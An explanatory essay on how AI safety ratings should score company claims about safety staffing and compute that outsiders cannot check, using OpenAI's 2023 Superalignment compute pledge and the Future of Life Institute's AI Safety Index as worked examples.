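# How AI lab ratings should credit safety staffing and compute claims that outsiders cannot check

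## What safety resourcing claims are and why raters cannot check them

A safety resourcing claim is a company's statement about how many people or how much computing power it gives, or will give, to safety work. AI companies make such claims in blog posts, interviews and answers to questionnaires. Raters are outside bodies or individuals that score AI companies on safety. When a company says it uses a fifth of its computing power for safety, a rater must decide how much that claim should count toward the company's grade, usually without any way to check whether it is true.

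### The raters and their readers

The press and business buyers follow the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

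AI Lab Watch is much smaller. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". Other raters have narrower scopes. The nonprofit SaferAI ranks companies' published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. Stanford researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose.

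People use these scores for different things. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's July report as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) took the same grades as raising questions about vendor governance, which is a buyer's concern. Both kinds of reader are unlikely to check the evidence behind a letter grade or notice how the rater's treatment of doubtful claims affected it. When Stein-Perlman replaced his first scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader replying to *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent was supposed to mean.

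Some ratings don't rely on company statements. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Anyone with access to the models can run such tests and check the results. But a refusal test covers only the model on sale today. It doesn't show how many people are working on the control of later, more capable systems, or whether they have the chips they need.

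### Why staff and compute matter to a rating

Raters care about staff and computing power as inputs because much safety work never becomes public, and research on future systems may show no result for years. It is informative to know that a company has almost nobody working on safety, whatever the company promises in press releases. The Future of Life Institute told xAI to "build a substantial safety team" because there was no evidence of a meaningful one. However, none of the 37 indicators in the institute's index counts safety staff or measures computing power used for safety. Staffing enters the index through a question in the company survey and through the reviewers' judgement.

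Safety staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the working hours of one full-time employee, so two people who each spend half their week on safety make one FTE. In practice, surveys use this definition loosely. The institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on each safety team, but told them to count each person once, under their primary team. An engineer who spends three days a week on safety and two on something else therefore counts as one FTE. Twenty engineers on other teams who each spend one day a week on safety aren't counted at all, even though their combined hours equal those of four full-time employees.

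Compute is the computing power that a company uses to train, run and study AI models, usually measured in chips or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job in GPU-hours (the GPU is the most common type of AI chip), along with the kind of work, the user and the chip model. Companies use several generations of chips at once, and new chips do far more arithmetic per hour than old ones, so Dean and Larsen also propose weighting the hours before adding them up. Without this weighting, a company could raise the apparent share of its compute that goes to safety by giving the safety team its oldest chips.

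Compute is also an uneven measure of effort. When Anthropic published figures on its own compute in September 2026, it said that safety research often needs far less computing power than training frontier models, so the share going to safety does not directly represent the company's overall commitment, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This point favors a company with a small number to report, but it is correct, because a team that reads model outputs and designs tests may do a great deal of work with few chips.

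### Promises, present-tense statements and reports of past spending

Companies make resourcing claims in three tenses, and the tense determines what evidence could settle the matter.

The standard example of a promise is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give 20 percent of its secured compute to research on controlling very capable AI. When a company makes a promise, there is no record yet of the promise being carried out, even inside the company. A rater can only judge whether the promise is sincere and likely to hold, and must come back later to see what happened.

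Z.ai, a Chinese developer, made a statement about the present when it answered the institute's staffing question by reporting a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical FTEs. It was the only one of the five companies returning the survey to give a number; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas without a headcount. Payroll records could confirm such a figure on the day the company reports it, but people resign and teams merge, so a rating published twice a year may include the figure for months after it stops being true.

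Reports of past resource use cover a period that has ended. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026. Such reports are the easiest of the three kinds of claim to audit, at least in principle, because the company can no longer change what it did in that period. A rater might reasonably want more of them.

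Claims about what a company has done are easy to confuse with claims about what it intends to do. A phrase like "we are committing a tenth of our researchers to safety" can describe a transfer that has already happened or one that the company plans. A rater who scores a plan as a completed transfer has made a mistake even if the company is honest.

### Confidential figures and undefined ones

Outsiders cannot check these claims either because the evidence is confidential or because the claims are too vague to be true or false. One way to tell which reason applies is to ask whether an auditor with every payroll record and compute log in the company could settle the claim. If so, the obstacle is confidentiality, and otherwise the claim is too vague.

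Confidentiality is the more familiar obstacle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Disclosure has recently worsened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that major gaps remain in areas including compute.

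Outsiders can estimate some of what companies withhold, but the estimates are not detailed enough to isolate safety resources. The research group Epoch AI split the spending of three AI companies into research compute, other compute, staffing and a remainder. For Anthropic, it had to start from press reports that the company projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch could not determine from those reports what Anthropic paid its staff, let alone its safety staff. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Such a scheme could solve the problem of confidentiality, but the claims would remain vague unless it also set the definitions.

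A claim is vague when it omits information needed to interpret its number, often the denominator of a percentage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses is not the same as the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. "Ten percent of our compute" could therefore mean ten percent of the chips a developer owns or of the chips it uses, and either total may or may not include the chips that serve customers.

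An example disclosure in the blog version of the reallocation proposal shows how much a company's safety share depends on how it is calculated. In it, Larsen and Dean assign 64 percent of a company's compute to research on capabilities (making models more powerful), 4 percent to other research such as safety, and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, programs that screen a model's traffic for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. Safety research is then 4 percent of all compute but about 6 percent of research compute (4 parts in 68). Counting the classifiers as safety work doubles the share of all compute to 8 percent. Two companies that allocate their compute identically could therefore truthfully report 4 percent and 8 percent.

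A claim can also omit the period it covers. "We spend 6 percent on safety" could describe a whole year or one afternoon when the share was high. Anthropic named the week and the denominator for its figure, which makes it a confidential claim, because someone with the company's logs and its definition of safety work could recompute it. That week in July may not be representative of the year, since a large training run in the same week would lower the safety share and a quiet week would raise it.

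A funding commitment can state a precise total but leave the share for safety undefined. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to a commitment by its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, to invest at least $1 billion within twelve months, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. An auditor could confirm that the $1 billion was invested, but not how much of it must go to resilience for that to count as a core focus.

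The hardest term to define is "safety work". Suppose a company announces that it has 100 safety staff. Of these, 70 build and maintain product filters, which stop the current chatbot from giving out dangerous or abusive material. The other 30 study whether future models might deceive their developers and how to keep such models under control. If the company has 2,000 technical employees, safety staff make up 5 percent of them when filter work counts as safety work and 1.5 percent when it doesn't. As shares of a total workforce of 5,000, the figures are 2 percent and 0.6 percent. The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, though all four accurately describe the same company.

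Both definitions have merit. Filters prevent real harm now, and a company that skimped on them would deserve a worse grade. But a reader learns little from the figure of 70 about how well a company is preparing for systems that are hard to control. The institute's survey addresses this by asking companies to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Z.ai described its Safety Center's mission as immediate product safety, so its answer of more than ten becomes zero under the narrow definition.

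A rater also cannot look up the right boundary. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to draw one for a related purpose, limiting the compute that companies may spend on making models more capable. They concluded that the edges are too fuzzy for any classification to identify perfectly which work advances capabilities. They also designed their definition assuming that companies may reframe their activities to fall on its favourable side.

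### Three scoring rules and two errors

A rater faced with such a claim can follow one of three rules:

- **Full-credit rule:** score the claim as if it were true as stated.
- **Partial-credit rule:** score the claim at less than face value, by reading it narrowly or by weighting it by the chance that it is true.
- **Corroboration rule:** give the claim no credit until evidence from outside the company's own statements supports it.

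For the company that claims 100 safety staff, the full-credit rule gives credit for all 100. The partial-credit rule gives credit for 30 if the rater reads "safety" as research on future systems. It gives credit for 60 if the rater keeps the broad reading, thinks the claim is 60 percent likely to be true, and would count nobody if it were false. The corroboration rule gives no credit for now.

Any rule a rater adopts can go wrong in two ways. It can give a company a better grade for a safety team it never staffed, or it can give a company with 100 people working on safety the same score as a company with none. Raters already face the second risk without any formal rule. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI, the company with no visible safety team, had also failed to return the survey, so the missing evidence might mean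 that it had no team or only that it had not replied.

Both errors require a fact for the rater to get wrong. For a confidential claim, that fact exists in a log or a payroll file. If the claim is vague, the rater must first choose a reading, and can be mistaken only relative to that reading. A count of 100 is wrong if the claim means people doing research on future systems, but right if it means everyone with "safety" in their job description.

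How much each error matters depends on what the score is for. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss capabilities work labelled as something else, because a limit on compute fails if companies can get around it by relabelling. A rater with the same priority would accept denying credit to some real safety effort to avoid crediting effort that doesn't exist. A rater whose readers mainly want to know which companies are trying hardest might worry more about missing real effort, since giving a real team a zero would rank the companies wrongly.

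## What OpenAI promised in 2023 and what happened to the promise

OpenAI made its compute pledge on July 5, 2023, in a blog post that introduced a new research team, Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the post and were to lead the team. OpenAI set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI much smarter than humans to do what people intend.

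OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. At the top of the post, OpenAI introduced the team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating the same 20 percent "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

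### What the wording allows

In the opening version, "this effort" most naturally means the team. The later version gives the compute to a research problem, whoever works on it. Leike took the broader view within two weeks of the announcement, when Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to him that the new team might have about the most compute per person anywhere. Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said Superalignment might develop a method, and another team that was good at running things at scale might then use a lot of the compute. OpenAI's point about other teams therefore predates the trouble.

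Neither version covers all safety work, though. OpenAI wrote in the same post that the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to address misuse, bias and disinformation. A reader in July 2023 had little reason to think that a filter for ChatGPT would count toward the 20 percent.

The denominator is easier to establish. Leike told Wiblin that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had on order. He gave Daniel Filan (2023) the same definition in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it got more compute, Leike made no promise. He said it would depend on how things went, and that the work might need much less than the pledged amount or a lot more.

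By Leike's definition, the pledge was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It was easy to mistake for a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including what it secured later. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which leaves out "to date" and could include chips OpenAI had yet to order. Leike also used the shorthand "20% of OpenAI's compute" when he explained to Filan why the number was large.

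OpenAI also gave no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune), Kahn (2024) cited a person familiar with the team's work who listed what the pledge might have meant: 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. The person said nobody ever told the team which one OpenAI meant.

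These schedules differ in size as well as timing. Call the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 100 units, and let a unit-year be one unit running for one year. The possibilities then look like this:

- **Standing reservation:** OpenAI keeps a fifth of the stock assigned for the whole period, which gives 20 unit-years each year and 80 in total.
- **Even split:** OpenAI provides 5 unit-years each year, or 20 in total.
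- **Back-loading:** OpenAI provides 1 unit-year in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, which also makes 20.

### How a fixed amount shrinks

The share of OpenAI's compute that each of these represents depends on how fast that compute grows. A reasonable assumption is that the total triples every year. After *n* years it is then 3ⁿ times what it was in July 2023, so the standing reservation is 20/3ⁿ percent of the total and the even split is 5/3ⁿ percent.

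| Date | Total compute (July 2023 = 100) | Standing reservation, share of total | Even split, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

When the four years end in July 2027, the standing reservation would be about a quarter of one percent of the total. The share would still be small if most of the compute were left to the end. The 17 unit-years in the final year of the back-loaded schedule are about 0.6 percent of a year's compute at the July 2026 level.

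A promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have been far larger. If total compute stayed flat within each year and tripled at the end of it, OpenAI would have owed 20 unit-years in the first year, then 60, 180 and 540, for a total of 800. That is ten times the standing reservation and forty times the even split.

OpenAI's own figures support the assumption that its compute tripled each year. OpenAI put its compute, measured by electrical power, at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It gives year-end totals of 103,000 for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and about 1.7 million for 2025. On this measure, compute roughly quadrupled each year rather than tripled, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's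 newer GB200 does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100 for about 1.4 times the power.

Measured by spending, growth was somewhat slower in 2025. According to press reports that Epoch AI used as a cross-check, OpenAI's cloud computing bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold a year. Growth may slow a little from here. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and Epoch AI calculated that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5 times a year.

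The choice among these growth rates changes the last row of the table but not the pattern. The standing reservation is 1.3 percent of the total in July 2026 if the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and 0.3 percent if it grows by a factor of four.

The starting point is a larger uncertainty. OpenAI's published figures begin at the end of 2023, so the size of its July 2023 stock of chips is unknown. That stock also included orders, so it was larger than the set of chips OpenAI was running. If the orders were as large as the running capacity, a fifth of the whole would equal 40 percent of the chips then in use. Every share in the table would double if it were measured against chips in use, but the shares would fall just as fast.

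### Ten months of Superalignment

Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of the year. He said the company chose 20 percent because that was large enough to show it was serious, while a much larger figure would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train state-of-the-art models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and possibly larger than all the others combined.

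In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever also stopped directing the team. In December, the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI on May 14, 2024, and Leike announced his the next day.

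Leike explained himself in a series of posts on X on May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" while the research got harder to do. CNN (2024) reported the posts and OpenAI's confirmation that in recent weeks it had begun to dissolve the team and move its members into other research groups. A spokesperson said the new structure would help OpenAI achieve its superalignment objectives. Altman replied to Leike on X that "he's right we have a lot more to do". Leike's posts, as CNN quoted them, did not mention the 20 percent, and a team can be short of compute even if it receives all the compute it was promised.

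Kahn's article, published on May 21, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. They said the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for extra capacity, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. The sources said executives routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

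Five of the sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, which cost the team the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another disputed this and said that the problems had been there from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the pledge sincerely and neglected it after the fight. The other source's account makes it harder to believe that OpenAI ever had a plan for keeping it.

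Kahn's report is strong evidence that OpenAI did not keep a standing reservation of compute for the team, but weaker evidence that it broke the promise under readings that required less compute. A team that got nowhere near 20 percent could still have received 5 percent, and under a back-loaded schedule it would have been due only 1 or 2 percent in its first year. The same article includes an admission that the team had no agreed way of calculating what it was owed.

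### The exchange with the Senate

On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators wrote to Altman, requesting answers by August 13 (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its public commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

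The senators had changed the promise when they restated it. They left out the words "secured to date", which made the pledge sound like a share of all OpenAI's compute. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which covers much more work. And they asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by saying yes.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the July 2023 commitment was to give AI safety, over several years, at least 20 percent of the compute "we had secured". He wrote that the commitment was always meant to apply to safety efforts across the company and "not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. He didn't say how much of that compute had gone to safety work so far, or which teams had used it.

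Kwon correctly stated what the 20 percent was a share of, but his use of the past tense was easy to miss. The Indian broadcaster NDTV carried a report that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research. Altman's post on X the next day left out the qualification. He wrote that "at least 20% of the computing resources" would go to safety work throughout the company. Anyone who read only that post would reasonably have expected OpenAI to devote a fifth of all its computing resources to safety.

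Kwon was partly right about what the commitment had always meant, since OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin the same thing. But in 2023 those teams were expected to contribute to aligning superintelligence, while Kwon's version covers any safety work, which could include far more. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had passed to other teams and had become a project of probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. Much of that work went into making ChatGPT a good product. If it counts as safety work, OpenAI might have met the pledge without doing any of the research it announced in July 2023.

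### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI gave the first public figure for how much compute the team received. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it.

The 1 to 2 percent figure would mean that OpenAI delivered a tenth of its promise or less only if it and the promised 20 percent are shares of the same total. The 20 percent was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Tech Brew does not give the total for the 1 to 2 percent, which could be the same compute, all the compute OpenAI was running in a later month, or the part of it that went to research.

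The difference is large enough to affect the verdict. OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after the announcement. If compute was tripling yearly, the total had grown to about 250 units by then. One to 2 percent of the July 2023 stock is 1 to 2 units, well short of the 5 that an even split would require. The same percentages of all OpenAI's compute in May 2024 are 2.5 to 5 units, and the top of that range meets the even split.

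If the total was research compute, the answer falls somewhere in between. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, and that R&D had a higher share in 2024. If the 2024 share was 60 percent, to pick an illustrative figure, R&D had about 150 of the 250 units in May 2024, and 1 to 2 percent of that is 1.5 to 3 units.

For all of these totals, the team had far fewer than the 20 units that a standing reservation would have given it. The figure is consistent with Kahn's sources on the main point, but it can't be used to tell whether OpenAI fell behind a more modest schedule.

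If the 1 to 2 percent figure counts chips or chip-hours without weighting them by generation, the team's old hardware gave it an even smaller share of the actual computing. But the pledge covered compute secured by July 2023, so it could hardly have entitled the team to chips that OpenAI ordered later. The team could fairly have expected a mix of everything secured by that date, including the newer chips then on order.

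### Broken, or not yet due

The case that OpenAI broke its promise rests on what the promise was for. Leike told Filan that his strategy was to turn compute into alignment research, and that the commitment was an assurance to the team that "there will be compute to do this". He told Wiblin he was fairly confident the team would get more than the pledged amount if it had a good plan for using it. But Kahn's sources said that within ten months executives were refusing the team's requests for extra compute, although it was still far below the pledged amount, and that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

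The company also did not point to anyone else who was using the compute for the announced purpose. In May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that, according to Kahn, emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical ways of making future models safe. Tech Brew reported that an OpenAI representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak with researchers working on existential safety.

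OpenAI's defense is that the four years run until July 2027 and that it never said when in that period it would provide the compute. OpenAI could still catch up, because the amount is now small relative to its total compute. At the July 2026 level, the 20 unit-years of an even split are about 0.7 percent of one year's compute, and the 80 unit-years of a standing reservation are about 3 percent. These figures assume that OpenAI may use newer chips in place of 2023 chips, which few people would object to.

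Heavy compute use near the end would even have suited the original research plan. The team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research by itself, and Leike expected to need enormous amounts of compute once it existed. In July 2023 he said that the team had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use its compute wisely. But the refused requests suggest that it had projects waiting. Low use in the first year might have been sensible if the team had found little to do with the compute.

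The defense also requires reading the pledge as a total amount of compute that OpenAI can deliver at any time before the deadline. If the pledge was a standing reservation, OpenAI cannot make up later for any compute it failed to provide in 2023. It would have kept its word in the first year only if other teams were using the rest of the reserved compute on superintelligence alignment. No outsider can rule that out, but it would be odd for other teams to use nearly all of the compute while executives turned away the group that was supposed to supply the methods.

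The evidence establishes that the Superalignment team did not get a fifth of the July 2023 compute, but not that OpenAI has breached the literal wording of its promise. It probably can't establish a breach before July 2027. But the literal promise was much smaller than the one many people heard, and Altman's restatement in 2024 made the misunderstanding worse.

### Five dates for testing the rules

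A rater's score for this pledge would have depended on when the rater gave it. The public evidence differed most at five dates.

| Test date | What the public knew |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The announcement, and Leike's explanation to Filan of what "secured to date" meant. There was no performance to judge yet. |
| Early May 2024 | The same promise, ten months old, and a published paper from the team. No figure or complaint about its compute had come out. |
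| End of May 2024 | Leike's posts, OpenAI's confirmation to CNN that it was dissolving the team, and Kahn's report of refused requests and a share far below 20 percent. |
| August 2024 | The senators' question, Kwon's reply that the pledge covered the whole company and still stood, and Altman's restatement. OpenAI had given no figure for compute used. |
| April 2026 | The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent on the oldest hardware, as Tech Brew carried it, without a stated total. |

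By every account, the team had already been short of compute for months by early May 2024. A rater who changed the score between then and the end of May would have been responding to newly public information, since the amount of compute the team was getting had changed little. The figure that appeared in April 2026 describes a team that OpenAI had dissolved almost two years earlier, so it is better evidence of whether the earlier scores were right than of how much compute OpenAI was giving to safety in 2026.

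## The case for taking company statements at their word

The full-credit rule has advantages, even though it looks naive after the reports about how little compute the Superalignment team received. A rater who followed it would have scored OpenAI's pledge at 20 percent at each of the five test dates. The AI Safety Index partly depends on the same rule. In its summer 2026 methodology, the Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

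### Why a rater might score claims as stated

Checking claims takes time that raters don't have. Rating nine companies on 37 indicators means filling 333 entries. The institute sent out its survey on April 20, 2026, and stopped collecting evidence on June 3, a little over six weeks later. Fortune (2024) needed half a dozen inside sources to report on one team's compute, and a figure for that team's share didn't appear for almost two more years. Someone who runs a rating alone, as Stein-Perlman did, can record what companies say but can't investigate much of it.

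A rater who rejects a company's figure has to choose another. Nobody has a record of how often AI companies' staffing and compute claims turn out to be true, because outsiders have checked so few of them. If a company claims 20 percent, a rater who thinks the claim is 60 percent likely to be true might credit 12 percent, while one who thinks it is 40 percent likely might credit 8 percent. Neither could show that the other was wrong. If they gave full credit, both would record 20 percent. The institute avoided this kind of guess when it prepared evidence on Chinese companies. It told its reviewers that companies might be more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, than to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China, or the reverse might be true. It then summarized the Chinese rules and let the reviewers draw their own conclusions.

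When full credit produces a wrong score, the score is also usually too high, because companies have little reason to understate their safety effort. A reader who distrusts a company can therefore discount its score. If raters apply their own discounts, a reader who sees a score of 12 percent can't tell whether the company claimed 12 and the rater believed it, or claimed 20 and the rater had doubts. The advantage of full credit mostly disappears when the rater ranks companies, because the ranking favors those that exaggerate most.

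The best argument for giving company statements full credit is probably that the same statement earns the same score whichever company makes it. What outsiders know about a company depends heavily on whether its current and former employees talk to reporters. In the summer 2026 index, some reviewers found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reported incidents either. That could mean the companies treat their staff well or that few reporters are looking. A rater who discounted claims because of bad press would mark down the companies that reporters cover most closely.

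The Future of Life Institute has chosen uniform treatment before. In the first edition of its index, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it considered adding a third of a point for companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It dropped the idea for simplicity, after finding that the ranking was the same either way.

When a rater publishes a company's exact claim beside its score, the company is easier to hold to its word. The senators who misstated OpenAI's pledge in 2024 could have asked a more precise question if a rater had already published the pledge's terms.

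The 2026 index shows how useful such a record can be. In version 1.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that in some circumstances it "would put on hold" further deployment or development. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" doing so, and in versions 3.0 and 3.1 the institute found no such commitment. A rater could keep the same record while giving the promises no credit, but full credit adds a score that the rater must publicly take back if the promise fails.

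### How the AI Safety Index uses company statements

The institute's staff collect facts about each company into grading sheets, one for each of six domains. They prefer the companies' own documents to secondary reporting, and add benchmark results, news reports and the survey answers, which they label as such. The seven reviewers then grade each company in the domains they know best. The indicators have no fixed weights. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

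The assumption that official reports are truthful therefore matters most when the staff fill in the sheets. Reviewers receive a company's statement as part of the evidence and can still give it little weight. This division of labor is reasonable because it keeps the evidence uniform and leaves the weighing to reviewers, whom the institute chose for their judgement.

Although no indicator measures safety staff or compute, claims about resources can still affect a grade. For example, the risk governance sheet in the Safety Frameworks domain presents each company's framework alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies should give the people responsible for serious risks appropriate human, financial and computational resources. In its framework, Meta promises its Director of Alignment and Risk sufficient resources of all three kinds. Anthropic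 makes its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, responsible for allocating sufficient resources. Neither company gives an amount.

The same sheet includes the survey answers about safety teams, and here company statements seem to have raised some grades. According to the institute, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly higher grades in this domain because reviewers recognized their dedicated safety teams. Both received a D-, while DeepSeek, which had signed the same Chinese industry commitments and also had no published framework, received an F. The sheet's evidence of Z.ai's team is the company's own survey answer.

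The effect on the overall grade was small. If the team accounted for the whole 0.7-point difference between an F and a D-, it added about 0.12 points to Z.ai's overall score of 0.88, because each domain makes up a sixth of the total.

Resources also affect the Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One indicator tracks published research on extreme risks, and another covers support for outside researchers, including grants and allocated compute. The institute lists OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. It also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Outsiders can check these claims more easily than internal budgets because the money goes outside the company.

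Only the survey includes a direct question about staffing. The table lists the answers next to the institute's count of each company's safety papers from 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Teams named in the survey | Technical FTEs | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None given | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | None given | 40 |
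| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | None given | 28 |
| Meta | A preparedness, red teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | None given | 9 |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" | 0 |

OpenAI named the leaders of its two groups, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and listed work such as mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic linked to its teams' websites, and Meta linked to a safety report. These answers help readers find the teams' work but omit the one quantity requested.

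A full-credit rater who used the survey to compare staffing would credit Z.ai with at least ten people and Google DeepMind with none. That ranking is almost certainly wrong for research on future systems. Z.ai's team works on product safety, and the Future of Life Institute found no relevant papers from the company. In the first edition, the institute recorded that Google DeepMind's existential risk team reported having 30 to 50 staff. Scoring every statement equally therefore disadvantages companies that make no statement, because they get no credit.

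The blank may be a copying error rather than Google DeepMind's omission. The survey's preceding question was whether the company released the same model version that it had tested. OpenAI's column has an answer about "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and the same text appears in Google DeepMind's column. The published table evidently has at least one copying error, so a rater who takes company statements at their word also has to trust that they were transcribed correctly.

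### Scoring a text and believing it

Some ratings score what a company has written or disclosed, without judging whether it is true. When SaferAI assesses a safety framework, it looks at how the company says it will identify, analyze and reduce risks, and who will be responsible. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence, but the institute's own panel did the scoring. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose particular facts about their models and how they build them.

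Suppose a company writes, "We give 20 percent of our research compute to safety, and our board reviews the share every quarter." A rater scoring safety frameworks could give credit for naming an amount and a body that oversees it, and a rater scoring transparency could give credit for disclosing the share. Neither has to conclude that a fifth of the company's research compute actually goes to safety, as a rater scoring safety effort does when giving the claim full credit.

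If the company claimed 2 percent instead of 20, its transparency score should stay the same, because it would have disclosed just as much. Its framework score might fall a little if the rater thinks the amount is too low, but the credited share would fall by nine-tenths.

If the company invented the 20 percent figure, the framework rater has still described the document correctly. The transparency rater has a problem, because readers learn nothing about the company from a false figure, but the mistake is no larger than it would be for a false 2 percent. The full-credit rater has made a large mistake about what the score is supposed to measure. The success of text-based ratings therefore doesn't show that a safety rater can safely assume the same texts are true.

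A company can also publish a good safety framework but have implemented less of it than a competitor has of its own. The institute asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, while OpenAI said implementation was in progress. OpenAI got a C+ for Safety Frameworks and Google DeepMind got a C. Both grades could be fair, since the domain evaluates the published frameworks, but a reader who took them as a ranking of what the companies do would be misled. The answers about implementation are themselves company statements.

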